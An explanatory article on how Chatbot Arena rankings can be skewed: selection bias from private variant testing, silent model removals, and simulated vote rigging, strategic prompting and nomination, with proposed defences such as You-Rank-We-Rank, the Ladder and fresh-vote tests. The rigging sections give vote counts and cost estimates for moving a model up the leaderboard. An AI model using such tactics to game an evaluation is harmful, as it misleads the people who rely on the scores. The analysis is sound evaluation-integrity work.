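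"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. The paper's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. If human voters had made the same choices as the judge, that increase would have been worth about 205 points on Arena.

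Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard is not Arena, because ArenaHard's prompts never change and no human votes on the answers. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data can greatly improve results on a closely related test, but it doesn't establish how many points a developer would gain on the live leaderboard.

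The result also doesn't show whether the gain came from overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. The three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test that also featured in the Reflection 70B dispute. Singh and colleagues infer from the lack of improvement that the benefits were specific to Arena. But training on real conversations might teach a model to write more helpful answers without adding to its knowledge, and MMLU wouldn't measure that. A test with open-ended questions from a different group of users would have better distinguished overfitting from a general improvement in answers.

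The final version of the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Singh and colleagues kept the main figures in the abstract, including the 27 variants, the two largest data shares and the 112% gain. They now attributed that gain to ArenaHard by name, where the earlier abstract had mentioned only "the arena distribution", and they removed the companies' names. In their conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues repeat the 61.4% share for proprietary models and describe overfitting as a risk.

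### How many models Arena removed

In the spring of 2025, Arena's public code listed 47 of the 243 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found 205 that had effectively stopped appearing, averaging ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April, and described these as "silently deprecated".

The groups of 205 and 47 models must overlap by at least nine, because they add up to 252, nine more than the total number of models. Other figures in the paper suggest a much larger overlap. The paper counts about 87% of the 124 open models, or roughly 108, as silently removed, and reports that open models made up 66% of all silent removals. That implies a total of about 160 silent removals. The figure of 205 is therefore probably too high, although 160 is still more than three times the number of models on the official list.

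In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly. The remaining question is whether a model that users almost never see counts as removed. Because Arena gets a limited number of votes each day and samples new and leading models more heavily, older models could almost stop appearing without anyone deciding to retire them.

The evidence that Arena removed open models unfairly is weaker. By the paper's broader count, which includes official retirements, 80% of proprietary models had been removed, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source ones. If the type of licence made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large between proprietary and open models about 5% to 10% of the time. The groups differed more in how often models were removed without notice, which happened to only about half of the proprietary ones. This may be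 because Arena has to retire a proprietary model officially when the company behind it switches it off, whereas a downloadable model can remain available indefinitely.

Arena's written criteria could not settle such cases. Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three companies offered strictly better models at the same price or less. The researchers point out that the criteria did not define a series or explain which price applied to models that users could try for free on Arena.

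### Why removing models can distort the scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one fixed strength, which makes sense only if the conditions of the contest stay roughly the same. Conditions on Arena change over time. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Models that remain in the pool are judged under the new conditions, but a retired model has results only from the old ones.

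Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. Suppose the first half of the battles used only the first task and the second half used only the other. If D stayed throughout, it would win 45% of its battles with B, a deficit of about 35 points. If D left halfway, its win rate would remain at 10%, a deficit of about 380 points. The simulation divided the tasks less sharply between the two halves, but removing D also changed the order of the other models, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates all the scores together.

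Voters can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies Arena votes on fixed versions of models and reports that people's standards have risen. If voters became equally harsh towards all models, the winner of each battle would stay the same, but the ranking would shift if they began, for example, to care more about accuracy than friendliness.

Removals cause a more basic problem if they split the models into groups that never meet, because scores can't then be compared across groups. Suppose A and B have fought only each other, and so have C and D. Adding 500 points to both A and B would leave the predicted result of every recorded battle unchanged, so the votes don't show how A compares with C. The scores have a unique, finite solution only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

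In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, a well-connected set of pairings produced the correct order, while a sparse set misplaced four models. Singh and colleagues did not find that Arena's pairings had split in this way. Arena is also less vulnerable than the example suggests if it keeps old votes in the calculation, because a retired model can still link the opponents it once faced. The simulations show how removals could distort the ranking, but they do not measure how much removals did distort it.

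### Arena's rules in late 2026

The audit ended with five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, adopts one of them in full and parts of others:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena publishes the score of any public model once testing begins. It reports a private variant's results only to the developer, who may withdraw the variant early |
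| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal probabilities for public models, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
| List every retired model | A public list of all models retired from battles |

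The policy on unreleased models has become stricter in other ways. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it planned to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove the label once the released model had 2,000 new votes. It now labels the score of every model that it tested anonymously before release, but does not say how many votes are needed to remove the label. Another rule addresses the problem that Llama 4 Maverick exposed. A developer who wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

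Unreleased models can still appear in up to 80% of Arena's battles, because only 20% have to be between two public models. Arena also continues to share conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

The wording on sampling is less specific in the October version, which drops the example of new and leading models that Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gave in April. The list of retired models may also omit models that Arena rarely shows but has not formally retired. An outsider would have to repeat the scraping to find them.

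### The missing scores

Scraping can show that a model was on the site on a particular day, roughly how often it appeared and, in most cases, who made it, but not how other users voted. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they could not tell whether Meta had published the highest-scoring one or how far its score exceeded the others. They instead estimated the possible advantage with simulations and a small live test, and Arena disputes the size of their estimate.

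The variants may also not all have been candidates for the same release. Llama 4 came in more than one size, and some of the aliases may have been trials of different training methods. The scraped data would contain the same aliases whether a company was seeking a lucky score or wanted users' opinions before a launch. The paper's conclusion that leading companies appeared to take part willingly in gaming the scores therefore goes further than its evidence. Meta's internal messages or the full list of results might show why the company chose the version it entered.

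A later paper, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), reports that its audit also lacked complete private logs of candidate models, and that counts of a company's public submissions don't reveal how many versions it tried before each release. For one contested leaderboard claim, the paper's method could support the result if the developer had tried five versions, but not if it had tried twenty.

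## What a developer gains by submitting many versions of a model

Outsiders have not seen the scores of Meta's 27 variants, but they can calculate how much a developer should expect to gain from testing that many. The expected gain depends on the number of variants, the number of votes each receives and how much the variants differ in true quality. Most of the statistical argument between Singh and colleagues and Arena was about this last factor.

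### The best of several equal models

Suppose a developer enters N copies of one model, all with the same true score μ. Each copy meets different prompts and voters, so its measured score is μ plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that one copy scores below x. If the errors are independent, all N copies score below x with probability F(x)^N, and the expected highest score exceeds the true score by

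E[highest] − μ = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx,

where the integral runs over all values of x. Wherever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x). The integral is therefore positive for any N of two or more, unless the scores contain no error at all. Because the copies are identical, the whole excess is selection bias.

For normally distributed errors and a given number of copies, the excess is a fixed multiple of the standard error, the typical size of an error. The multiple is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly because each extra copy has to beat a maximum that is already high.

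The standard error comes from the Bradley-Terry model. After n battles between evenly matched models, the standard error of a model's strength is 2/√n. One unit of strength is worth 400/ln 10, or about 174 Arena points, so the standard error of an Arena score is about 347/√n. After 3,000 battles that is 6.3 points. Multiplying it by the figures above gives the selection bias in points:

| Identical copies | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
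|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Neighbouring models near the top of the leaderboard were about 3 points apart in early 2026, so 14 points would have moved a model up four or five places. The real gain would be somewhat smaller if the copies' errors were correlated. For example, an error in the opponents' scores that raises every copy equally adds nothing to the gain from picking the highest-scoring copy.

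### Arena's estimate and the audit's

In its reply to the audit, Arena put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties may explain most of the difference between that figure and the 14 points in the table. If a third of the votes were ties, and each counted as half a win for both models, the standard error would fall to 5.2 points and the bias to just under 12.

Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for the same case because they multiplied the standard error by √(2 ln N), a textbook approximation that is accurate only when N is very large. For 50 copies, it gives 2.80, while the exact multiple is 2.25. Using 2.25 also brings their answer to 14, so the two sides barely disagree about identical models.

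Arena argues in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the bias is tiny because models on the site have at least 3,000 battles. But Arena said in its reply that it used to announce models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. At 2,000 votes, the best of 50 copies would have a bias of about 17 points.

The much larger figures in the dispute come from a simulation in which the variants differ in quality. In the second version of the audit, the main text and an appendix say that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box says that testing ten raised it by about 100. These results cannot both come from the same simulation, because the expected best score rises with the number of variants. The abstract of the final conference version by Singh and colleagues gives no figure for the gain. The 50-point figure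 has better support because it appears in both the main text and the appendix.

Arena objected that the simulation involved no battles and drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance. The second version of the paper describes a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. This answers part of the objection, but Singh and colleagues still had to assume how much the variants differed. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the variants' measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Sampling error at 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of only 6 points, so nearly all the spread must have come from real differences between the variants. The 100-point gain from ten variants would require a standard deviation of 65 points.

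### Luck and real differences between variants

To see what the two sides were arguing about, suppose the variants' true scores vary around the developer's average with standard deviation τ, and the measurement error has standard deviation σ. If c is the multiple for N variants, the highest measured score exceeds the average by

c × √(τ² + σ²).

A fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this excess reflects real quality, and the rest is luck. Singh and colleagues give an example with 50 variants, 3,000 votes per variant and a τ of 20 points. They report a gain of about 56 points, again using the approximate multiple. The exact multiple gives 47 points, of which 43 reflect real quality and 4 are luck.

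Real differences between variants therefore increase the developer's total gain but reduce the selection bias. With 50 identical copies, the winner's score overstates its quality by 14 points. When the variants differ this much, the winner is usually a better variant, and its score is only 4 points too high.

Singh and colleagues say that if the variants differ, selection bias never disappears, however many votes they receive. After unlimited votes, the winner's real advantage over the developer's average variant remains. Arena argues that this is legitimate because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Arena is right as far as the accuracy of the published score is concerned, provided that the developer releases the winning variant.

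The score may still be a poor guide to quality outside Arena. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 50 variants is selecting for whatever Arena's voters like, which can include long answers and a cheerful tone. More votes would confirm that preference without showing that the model is better at anything else. The developer could check this by comparing the chosen variant with the others on unrelated tests.

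Testing many versions can also be unfair to other developers. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave one developer a slightly weaker family of models but let it test several and publish the best. That model outranked the only one a competitor had submitted from a stronger family. The ranking could still be correct for the two models users got, but the competitor could complain that it hadn't had the same chance to choose.

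Testing more variants also gives a developer more data. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Collecting more votes on the winner would not remove this benefit.

By this calculation, if Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and had received 3,000 votes each, picking the best would have added about 13 points. That is probably far too little to explain why the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick ranked thirty places below the customised one.

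### Two live tests with Cohere's models

Singh and colleagues also tried multiple submissions on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that interprets images, without telling Arena that the two were identical. They entered only two to limit the demand on voters' time. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

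The 95% intervals ran from 1046 to 1088 for the higher score and from 1030 to 1073 for the lower. Dividing half the width of each interval by 1.96 gives standard errors of about 11 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 15 points, so the 17-point gap is 1.1 standard errors. Two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time.

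Arena replied that the overlapping intervals showed no evidence of a real difference. That is true but doesn't refute the experiment, because the researchers already knew that the copies were identical. The experiment showed that chance alone could separate two copies by several places. One pair of copies can't establish the average gain, but the theory predicts that, with standard errors of 11 points, the higher-scoring of two copies will score 6 points above their true score on average.

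In the second test, they entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each of which did slightly better on a different set of benchmarks. Both had been candidates for release. One scored 1097 (interval 1072 to 1126) and the other 1059 (interval 1036 to 1077). Nine models ranked between them.

These intervals also overlap, but the evidence for a difference is stronger. The standard errors are about 14 and 10 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 17. The 38-point gap is 2.2 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a significant difference, so testing the gap is more reliable than checking for overlap.

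The result is less secure than it looks from the 3%. Singh and colleagues say they show the "extreme ends" of the two models' scores. If they chose the widest gap among several readings, the calculation overstates the evidence, for the same reason that the best of several variants looks better than it is. The experiment makes it likely that two release candidates can differ substantially on Arena, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

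### Why public copies help too

A developer can benefit from luck even without private testing. Hays and colleagues analyse an arena in which every entry is public and voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. All voters have the same underlying preferences, and none cheats. The only imperfection is the limited number of votes.

A clone gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. It also adds a competitor, which changes the opponents that every model faces and can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that the effect of the added competitor becomes small when there are many models and many votes for each pair. An extra copy then increases the developer's expected benefit, provided that the model has a reasonable chance of coming first on a leaderboard the developer cares about and that the developer isn't already almost certain to win there.

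If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, that developer has five of the 14 models, and its chance rises to 36%.

To estimate the effect in practice, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. For each model in turn, they added one to five clones, generated artificial votes and recorded the rank of the best copy. A single clone lifted some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest in categories such as coding and expert prompts, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. Models at the very top also gained little, since a model that is usually second can rise by only one place.

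These simulations show what cloning could achieve if the published scores were exactly right. They are not evidence that any developer has done it. A developer may also have good reasons to publish several similar models, such as offering different prices or speeds.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that removes most of the benefit without requiring the arena to detect clones. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models. The arena calculates the usual scores, then gives each model the lowest of its own score and the scores of all the models its developer ranked above it.

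Cohere's two identical copies, for example, scored 1069 and 1052. If Cohere had listed the higher-scoring copy first, both scores would have stood. If it had listed the other copy first, both would have received 1052. In either case, Cohere's best score would have been whatever the first-listed copy earned. Since Cohere could not know in advance which copy would be luckier, the second copy would have brought no expected gain from luck.

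The rule has to use the lowest score because averaging would leave half of the expected gain from luck in place for two clones. If the developer listed the unlucky Aya copy first, averaging would give both copies 1060.5, which is still better than 1052. The machine-learning conference ICML has tried a related scheme in which authors rank their own papers, and the method behind it effectively averages scores that contradict an author's ranking.

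In the simulations, You-Rank-We-Rank reduced the average gain from cloning to about zero, although a few models still rose by up to two places because the clones changed the competition. When developers ranked their models correctly, the extra information also brought the overall ranking closer to the true order.

The rule's main drawback is that the arena has to rely on developers' judgment. If a developer lists a model with a true score of 1400 above one with 1450, the rule lowers the better model's score to 1400, and no number of votes will correct the error. In the simulations, the rule improved accuracy when developers made moderate mistakes but made the ranking worse when the mistakes were very large.

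Developers may also have reason to lie about how their models compare. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and wants the open model to lead the ranking of open models. If it honestly ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low score for that model could also lower the open model's score. Listing the open model first avoids this risk.

Hays and colleagues offer two variations. One applies the developer's ranking only when the models' confidence intervals overlap, so enough votes can correct a mistake in that ranking. The other makes the correction separately within each leaderboard. This removes the incentive to lie in the example above, but two models could appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

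Neither variation prevents a developer from submitting clones one after another. The developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, then add another copy at the top of its own ranking, and repeat this until one scored well by chance. To prevent this, an arena would have to restrict how developers revise their rankings or limit how often they submit.

### Repeated submissions to a fixed test

Selection is a more serious problem on a test with a fixed answer key, such as ImageNet. If a participant submits 200 sets of random guesses on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best set should score about 51.4%. But the participant can raise the score to about 53% by keeping only the sets that scored above 50% and answering each question by majority vote among them. The participant should still get only about 50% on new questions.

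Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). The server reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant whose first guesses scored 50% would learn a new score from only about 2% of further random attempts, which leaves almost no information for the majority-vote trick to use.

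Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the reported best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions, even if participants adapt each submission to earlier results. For k submissions and n test questions, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). However, participants don't see improvements smaller than the margin. Another version of the method sets the margin automatically from the statistical uncertainty in the comparison.

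The problem persists with newer AI systems. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that when developers reuse test questions while tuning prompts or programs, the winning version's score may not reflect its performance on new data.

Arena is less exposed to the majority-vote trick because it keeps collecting new prompts and has no hidden answer key. It could still apply the Ladder's principle to private tests by telling a developer a new variant's score only if it beat the previous best by, say, 15 points. That would hide most small gains from luck, but also real improvements worth several places on the leaderboard.

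### Testing for selection with fresh votes

A lucky score should fall when new people vote on the same model. This suggests a test that needs no access to the discarded variants. Let S₁ be the model's score from the n₁ votes available at launch, and S₂ its score from n₂ later votes. The test statistic is

z = (S₁ − S₂) / (347 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

If the developer did not select the model for its score and nothing else has changed, z should be close to zero on average. A value above 1.645 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

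An outsider can estimate S₂ even if the leaderboard publishes only a running score that combines old and new votes. Suppose a model launches at 1450 with 3,000 votes and later stands at 1444 with 9,000. If the other models' scores are stable, the 6,000 new votes must have produced a score of about

(9,000 × 1444 − 3,000 × 1450) / 6,000 = 1441.

The score on fresh votes is 9 points lower than at launch. The standard error of that difference is 7.8 points, so z is 1.2, and chance could easily produce a drop of this size.

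This is typical of what one launch can reveal. The table below assumes 3,000 votes before launch and 3,000 after, with a 5% false-positive rate. The last column gives the number of similar launches an investigator would have to average to reach 80% power.

| Variants tested | Expected fall in points | Power with one launch | Launches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 identical | 10 | 25% | 5 |
| 27 identical | 13 | 38% | 3 |
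| 27 with true scores varying by a standard deviation of 20 | 4 | 11% | 34 |

More fresh votes help only up to a point, because they don't reduce the error in the launch score. For the best of 27 identical variants, even unlimited fresh votes would raise the power for a single launch only to about 76%. Averaging over several launches works better because it tends to cancel out the random errors but not the fall caused by selection.

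The last row is the most realistic case and the hardest to detect. When variants really differ in quality, luck adds little to the winner's score, so the score falls little later. The test can measure how much selection bias remains in published scores, but not how many versions a developer tried, because even 50 very different variants might leave almost no bias to detect.

Investigators should study every launch from a given period or a random sample of launches. If they studied only models that took first place, they would find falling scores even without private testing, because models that reach the top have usually had some good luck.

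Estimating selection bias from a fall in scores also requires a comparison group, because scores can fall for other reasons. Voters' tastes or prompts may change, a company may alter its model after release, or the released model may never have been the same as the tested one. Models launched at the same time without private testing would face the same changes in voters and prompts. If scores fell by 5 points in that group and by 12 among privately tested models, the 7-point difference would be a better estimate of selection bias than the full 12.

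No published study appears to have pooled Arena launches in this way. Outsiders could try it with old copies of the leaderboard that include scores and vote counts, but they would have to guess which models had many private variants. Arena knows how many variants each model had and could separate the votes cast before each release from those cast after it. Its technical note says that even a short period of further voting makes the bias negligible, but gives no before-and-after results for actual launches.

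### Arena's provisional label

Fresh votes remove selection bias completely only if the arena discards the votes that the developer used to choose the model. If it combines old and new votes, the remaining bias is roughly

original bias × n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

The label that Arena proposed in 2025 would have disappeared after 2,000 fresh votes. If a developer picked the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants after 2,000 votes on each, that variant's score would be biased upward by about 16 points, and 8 points of bias would remain when the label disappeared. Reducing the bias to below 2 points would take about 14,000 fresh votes.

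The proposal covered only developers with more than ten variants, so the best of ten identical variants with 2,000 votes each would have had no label despite a bias of 12 points. The October 2026 rule covers every anonymously tested model, but Arena doesn't say whether it drops the earlier votes when it removes the label.

Hays and colleagues point out that developers cannot benefit from lucky private results if the public score uses only votes cast after the release. Discarding the earlier votes makes the score less precise. With 2,000 new votes, the 95% interval would be about 15 points either way, compared with 11 if Arena also kept 2,000 earlier votes. But the narrower interval would be misleading for a model chosen as the best of many, because it would be centred on a score that was too high.

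## How many votes it takes to change a ranking in simulations

Unlike selective disclosure, which exploits luck in honest votes, vote rigging adds dishonest votes that a test has to find among thousands of ordinary ones. To estimate how many votes a rigger would need, researchers have added or altered votes in copies of past Arena voting records, which are public, and recalculated the ranking.

### Votes for the target model

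A rough formula gives the scale. Suppose a model has had n honest battles against opponents of about its own strength, and a rigger adds r battles that it always wins. Its win rate rises from one half to (n/2 + r)/(n + r), which raises its Arena score by about

347 × r/(n + r) points.

For a model with 10,000 honest battles, 100 rigged wins add 3.4 points to its score. Near the top of the leaderboard in early 2026, that was enough to overcome the average gap between neighbouring models. It is also close to the standard error of the model's score, which is 347/√n for n honest battles, or 3.5 points here. In general, about √n rigged wins shift a score by one standard error, so the change looks like chance to anyone who sees only the scores.

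*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives more detailed estimates from a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when that model seemed to be present. The study counted the attacker's votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the attacker sent, whether or not a vote followed.

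| Change in rank | Target's honest votes | Rigged votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Most moves of a single place took fewer than 1,000 votes, but raising the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236. Pushing the third-placed model down one place took 3,125, because that model already had 77,509 honest votes.

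Sending enough prompts is harder for an attacker than casting enough votes. With 129 models in the pool and even sampling, a given model appears in about one battle in 65, so the attacker who lifted a model from fifth to first had to send 206,000 prompts to cast 3,127 votes. An operator can look for users who send many prompts but rarely vote. New models are easier to manipulate because Arena shows them more often and they have fewer honest votes to outweigh.

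The study estimated that an attack on an undefended site would cost about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognise the target. Arena has always had some defences, and the cost of accounts depends on its checks. Discounting repeated prompts, one possible defence, would add an estimated $2.20 or so to the attacker's cost per interaction. At that price, the move from second to first would cost about $99,000 and the move from fifth to first about $450,000. Developers would pay less to promote their own models, which they can recognise more easily.

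### Votes in battles without the target

A rigger can save interactions by also voting in battles that don't include the target. This works because of how the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes. At the best-fitting strengths, the number of wins that the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually has:

A's recorded wins = the sum of P(A beats its opponent) over all A's battles.

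Suppose A ranks just below B, and a rigger votes for a third model, C, in battles between B and C. C's score rises, so the formula now predicts fewer wins for A against C than A has actually had, and A's score has to rise to match its record. B's score falls because of its new losses. If A and B have met, B's fall pulls A's score down a little, but B's score usually drops much more, so A can overtake B without receiving any new votes.

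*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* simulated an attacker trying to raise one target model's rank, using about 1.7 million past votes and 129 models. The attacker took part in 20,000 new battles. When the attacker rigged only the votes in battles that included the target, about 310 on average, the target rose four places. When the attacker rigged all 20,000, the target rose about ten. The target still rose five or six places when it appeared in none of the battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by at most one place.

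The models in this test started at about 92nd place on average, so the results are weak evidence about the top of the leaderboard. They do suggest that an investigator who looks only for accounts that favour one model could miss much of an attack. Even with a filter that discarded every vote in which a model with a predicted win rate above 70% had lost, the attacker gained about six places. Such a filter would also remove many honest votes, since a model with a 75% chance of winning should lose one battle in four.

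### The Borda count

The balance between predicted and recorded wins also explains the link to the Borda count. Suppose every pair of models has met equally often. If A has a higher strength than B, the formula predicts more wins for A than for B, both against every other opponent and in battles between the two. A must therefore have more recorded wins in total, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is a ranking by total wins, which is what the Borda count produces.

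Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this result for voters who disagree, assuming unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to be compared. Hays and colleagues note that the two rankings may differ when some pairs are compared more often than others. Arena's weighting by inverse probability is meant to correct for uneven sampling, so its ranking should stay fairly close to a Borda count.

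Adding a model can reverse a Borda result even if no voter changes their mind. Suppose three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. Each voter gives a model one point for every model they rank below it, so B leads by three points to two. Somebody then adds C, which B's three supporters rank last and A's two supporters rank between A and B. A now wins with seven points to B's six and C's two, although three of the five voters still prefer B to A.

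Voters can exploit the same rule by misreporting their preferences. A's supporters can vote for C over B even if they think B is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose feedback trains an AI system have a similar incentive to lie.

### Strategic voting, prompting and nomination

Fleisig and colleagues tested three ways of exploiting these weaknesses on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. They tried strategic prompting, strategic voting in any battle (with or without the target model), and what they call strategic nomination, which is adding models that lose to the target but beat its rivals.

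| Strategy | Limit in the simulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | 10 added models | 15 places |
| Nomination followed by prompting | Both limits | 45 places |

The largest gains were unusual. With strategic voting, 23 of the 55 models rose more than ten places. Most models gained between one and seven places from nomination. When the researchers combined nomination with prompting, only nine models rose more than ten places, so the 45-place rise is an outlier. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes were enough to raise many models two or three places.

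The results for prompting may be too high. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked best, then added copies of existing battles in that language. Some languages had as few as 20 battles, which gives a win rate a standard error of 11 percentage points. Picking the best of about 40 languages therefore partly selects for luck, and copying those battles thousands of times makes a lucky result look like a real strength. The regression in the paper fits this explanation, because models gained more when their best language had fewer battles. Someone who wrote new prompts in that language would probably gain less.

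Arena could easily notice a surge of prompts in Hungarian, but it would have more trouble telling a surge in mathematics or creative writing from a change in users' interests. Choosing prompts by traits such as these still moved a model up the ranking by up to 14 places. Some voting rules give the same result however many copies of a candidate run, but they don't protect against repeated prompts. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that ignoring repeated votes would go against the basic idea of an election.

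Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter of its original size to twice its original size, and manipulating 10% of the votes produced roughly the same gain each time. This means the number of votes needed grows about in proportion to the total. In their simulations, manipulating 2% of the votes moved a model up two or three places. If this held for Arena's main text leaderboard, which the researchers estimate has more than 5 million votes, the same gain would take at least 100,000 votes. But they created the larger datasets by resampling the same 100,000 votes, so they did not test a leaderboard with more models or smaller gaps between them.

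Rigging is also easier to detect when a model has more battles, because random error shrinks as votes accumulate, while the effect of a fixed percentage of rigged wins does not. Rigged wins equal to 1% of a model's battles shift its score by one standard error if it has 10,000 battles and by ten if it has a million.

### Harmonic weighting

Fleisig and colleagues borrowed an idea from elections in Nauru to limit strategic nomination. In the ordinary Borda count, points fall by the same amount from each place to the next. Nauru's version gives one point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so adding candidates at the bottom of the list changes little. Political scientists have documented strategic voting and nomination in both Nauru and Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and found them far less effective in Nauru.

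For AI models, the researchers first ranked the models by their head-to-head results, then multiplied the wins of the model at rank r by

(1 − β) + β/r.

Setting β to zero gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking, and higher values give more weight to wins by leading models. With β at 0.75, the largest gain from added models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. The method prevents the largest jumps but still allows small ones, which are enough to change first place when the leaders are close.

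The weighting also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating. It reversed the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models. The scores no longer match win rates. If the models ranked first and tenth had each won half of their battles against each other, the weighted calculation would treat the first as having won about 75%. Fleisig and colleagues did not test whether the method would reduce strategic voting or prompting on Arena data.

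### How a few honest votes can decide first place

A ranking can be fragile without any attack. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they used an influence function, which estimates the effect of each vote without recalculating the ranking. If L is one model's lead over another, removing a vote changes it by about

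ΔL ≈ −(y − p) × dᵀH⁻¹x.

Here y is 1 if the first model in the battle won and 0 if it lost, and p is the win probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave it. The difference y − p measures how surprising the result was. The vector x has +1 for the first model in the battle, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, and d does the same for the two models whose score gap is the lead L. The matrix H is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all votes, so it grows as votes accumulate. A vote therefore has the most influence if its result was surprising, if it involved one of the two models that L compares, and if there are few other votes on that model. The researchers then removed the most influential votes and refitted the whole ranking to check the estimate.

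Removing two votes from a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models changed which model ranked first. Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places, and in each removed vote one of them had lost to a much weaker model. One prompt asked for help with a Python package and the other for programming projects to put on a CV. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, its judgment differed from the human voter's both times.

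Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the search on the same data and also tried reversing votes. Their method changed the leader by removing five votes or flipping three. The two studies also examined other datasets, including basketball results:

| Dataset | Results | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flipped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
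|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, images | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Neither search is certain to find the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the ranking, so the figures are upper limits. For web development, one study's figure is ten times the other's.

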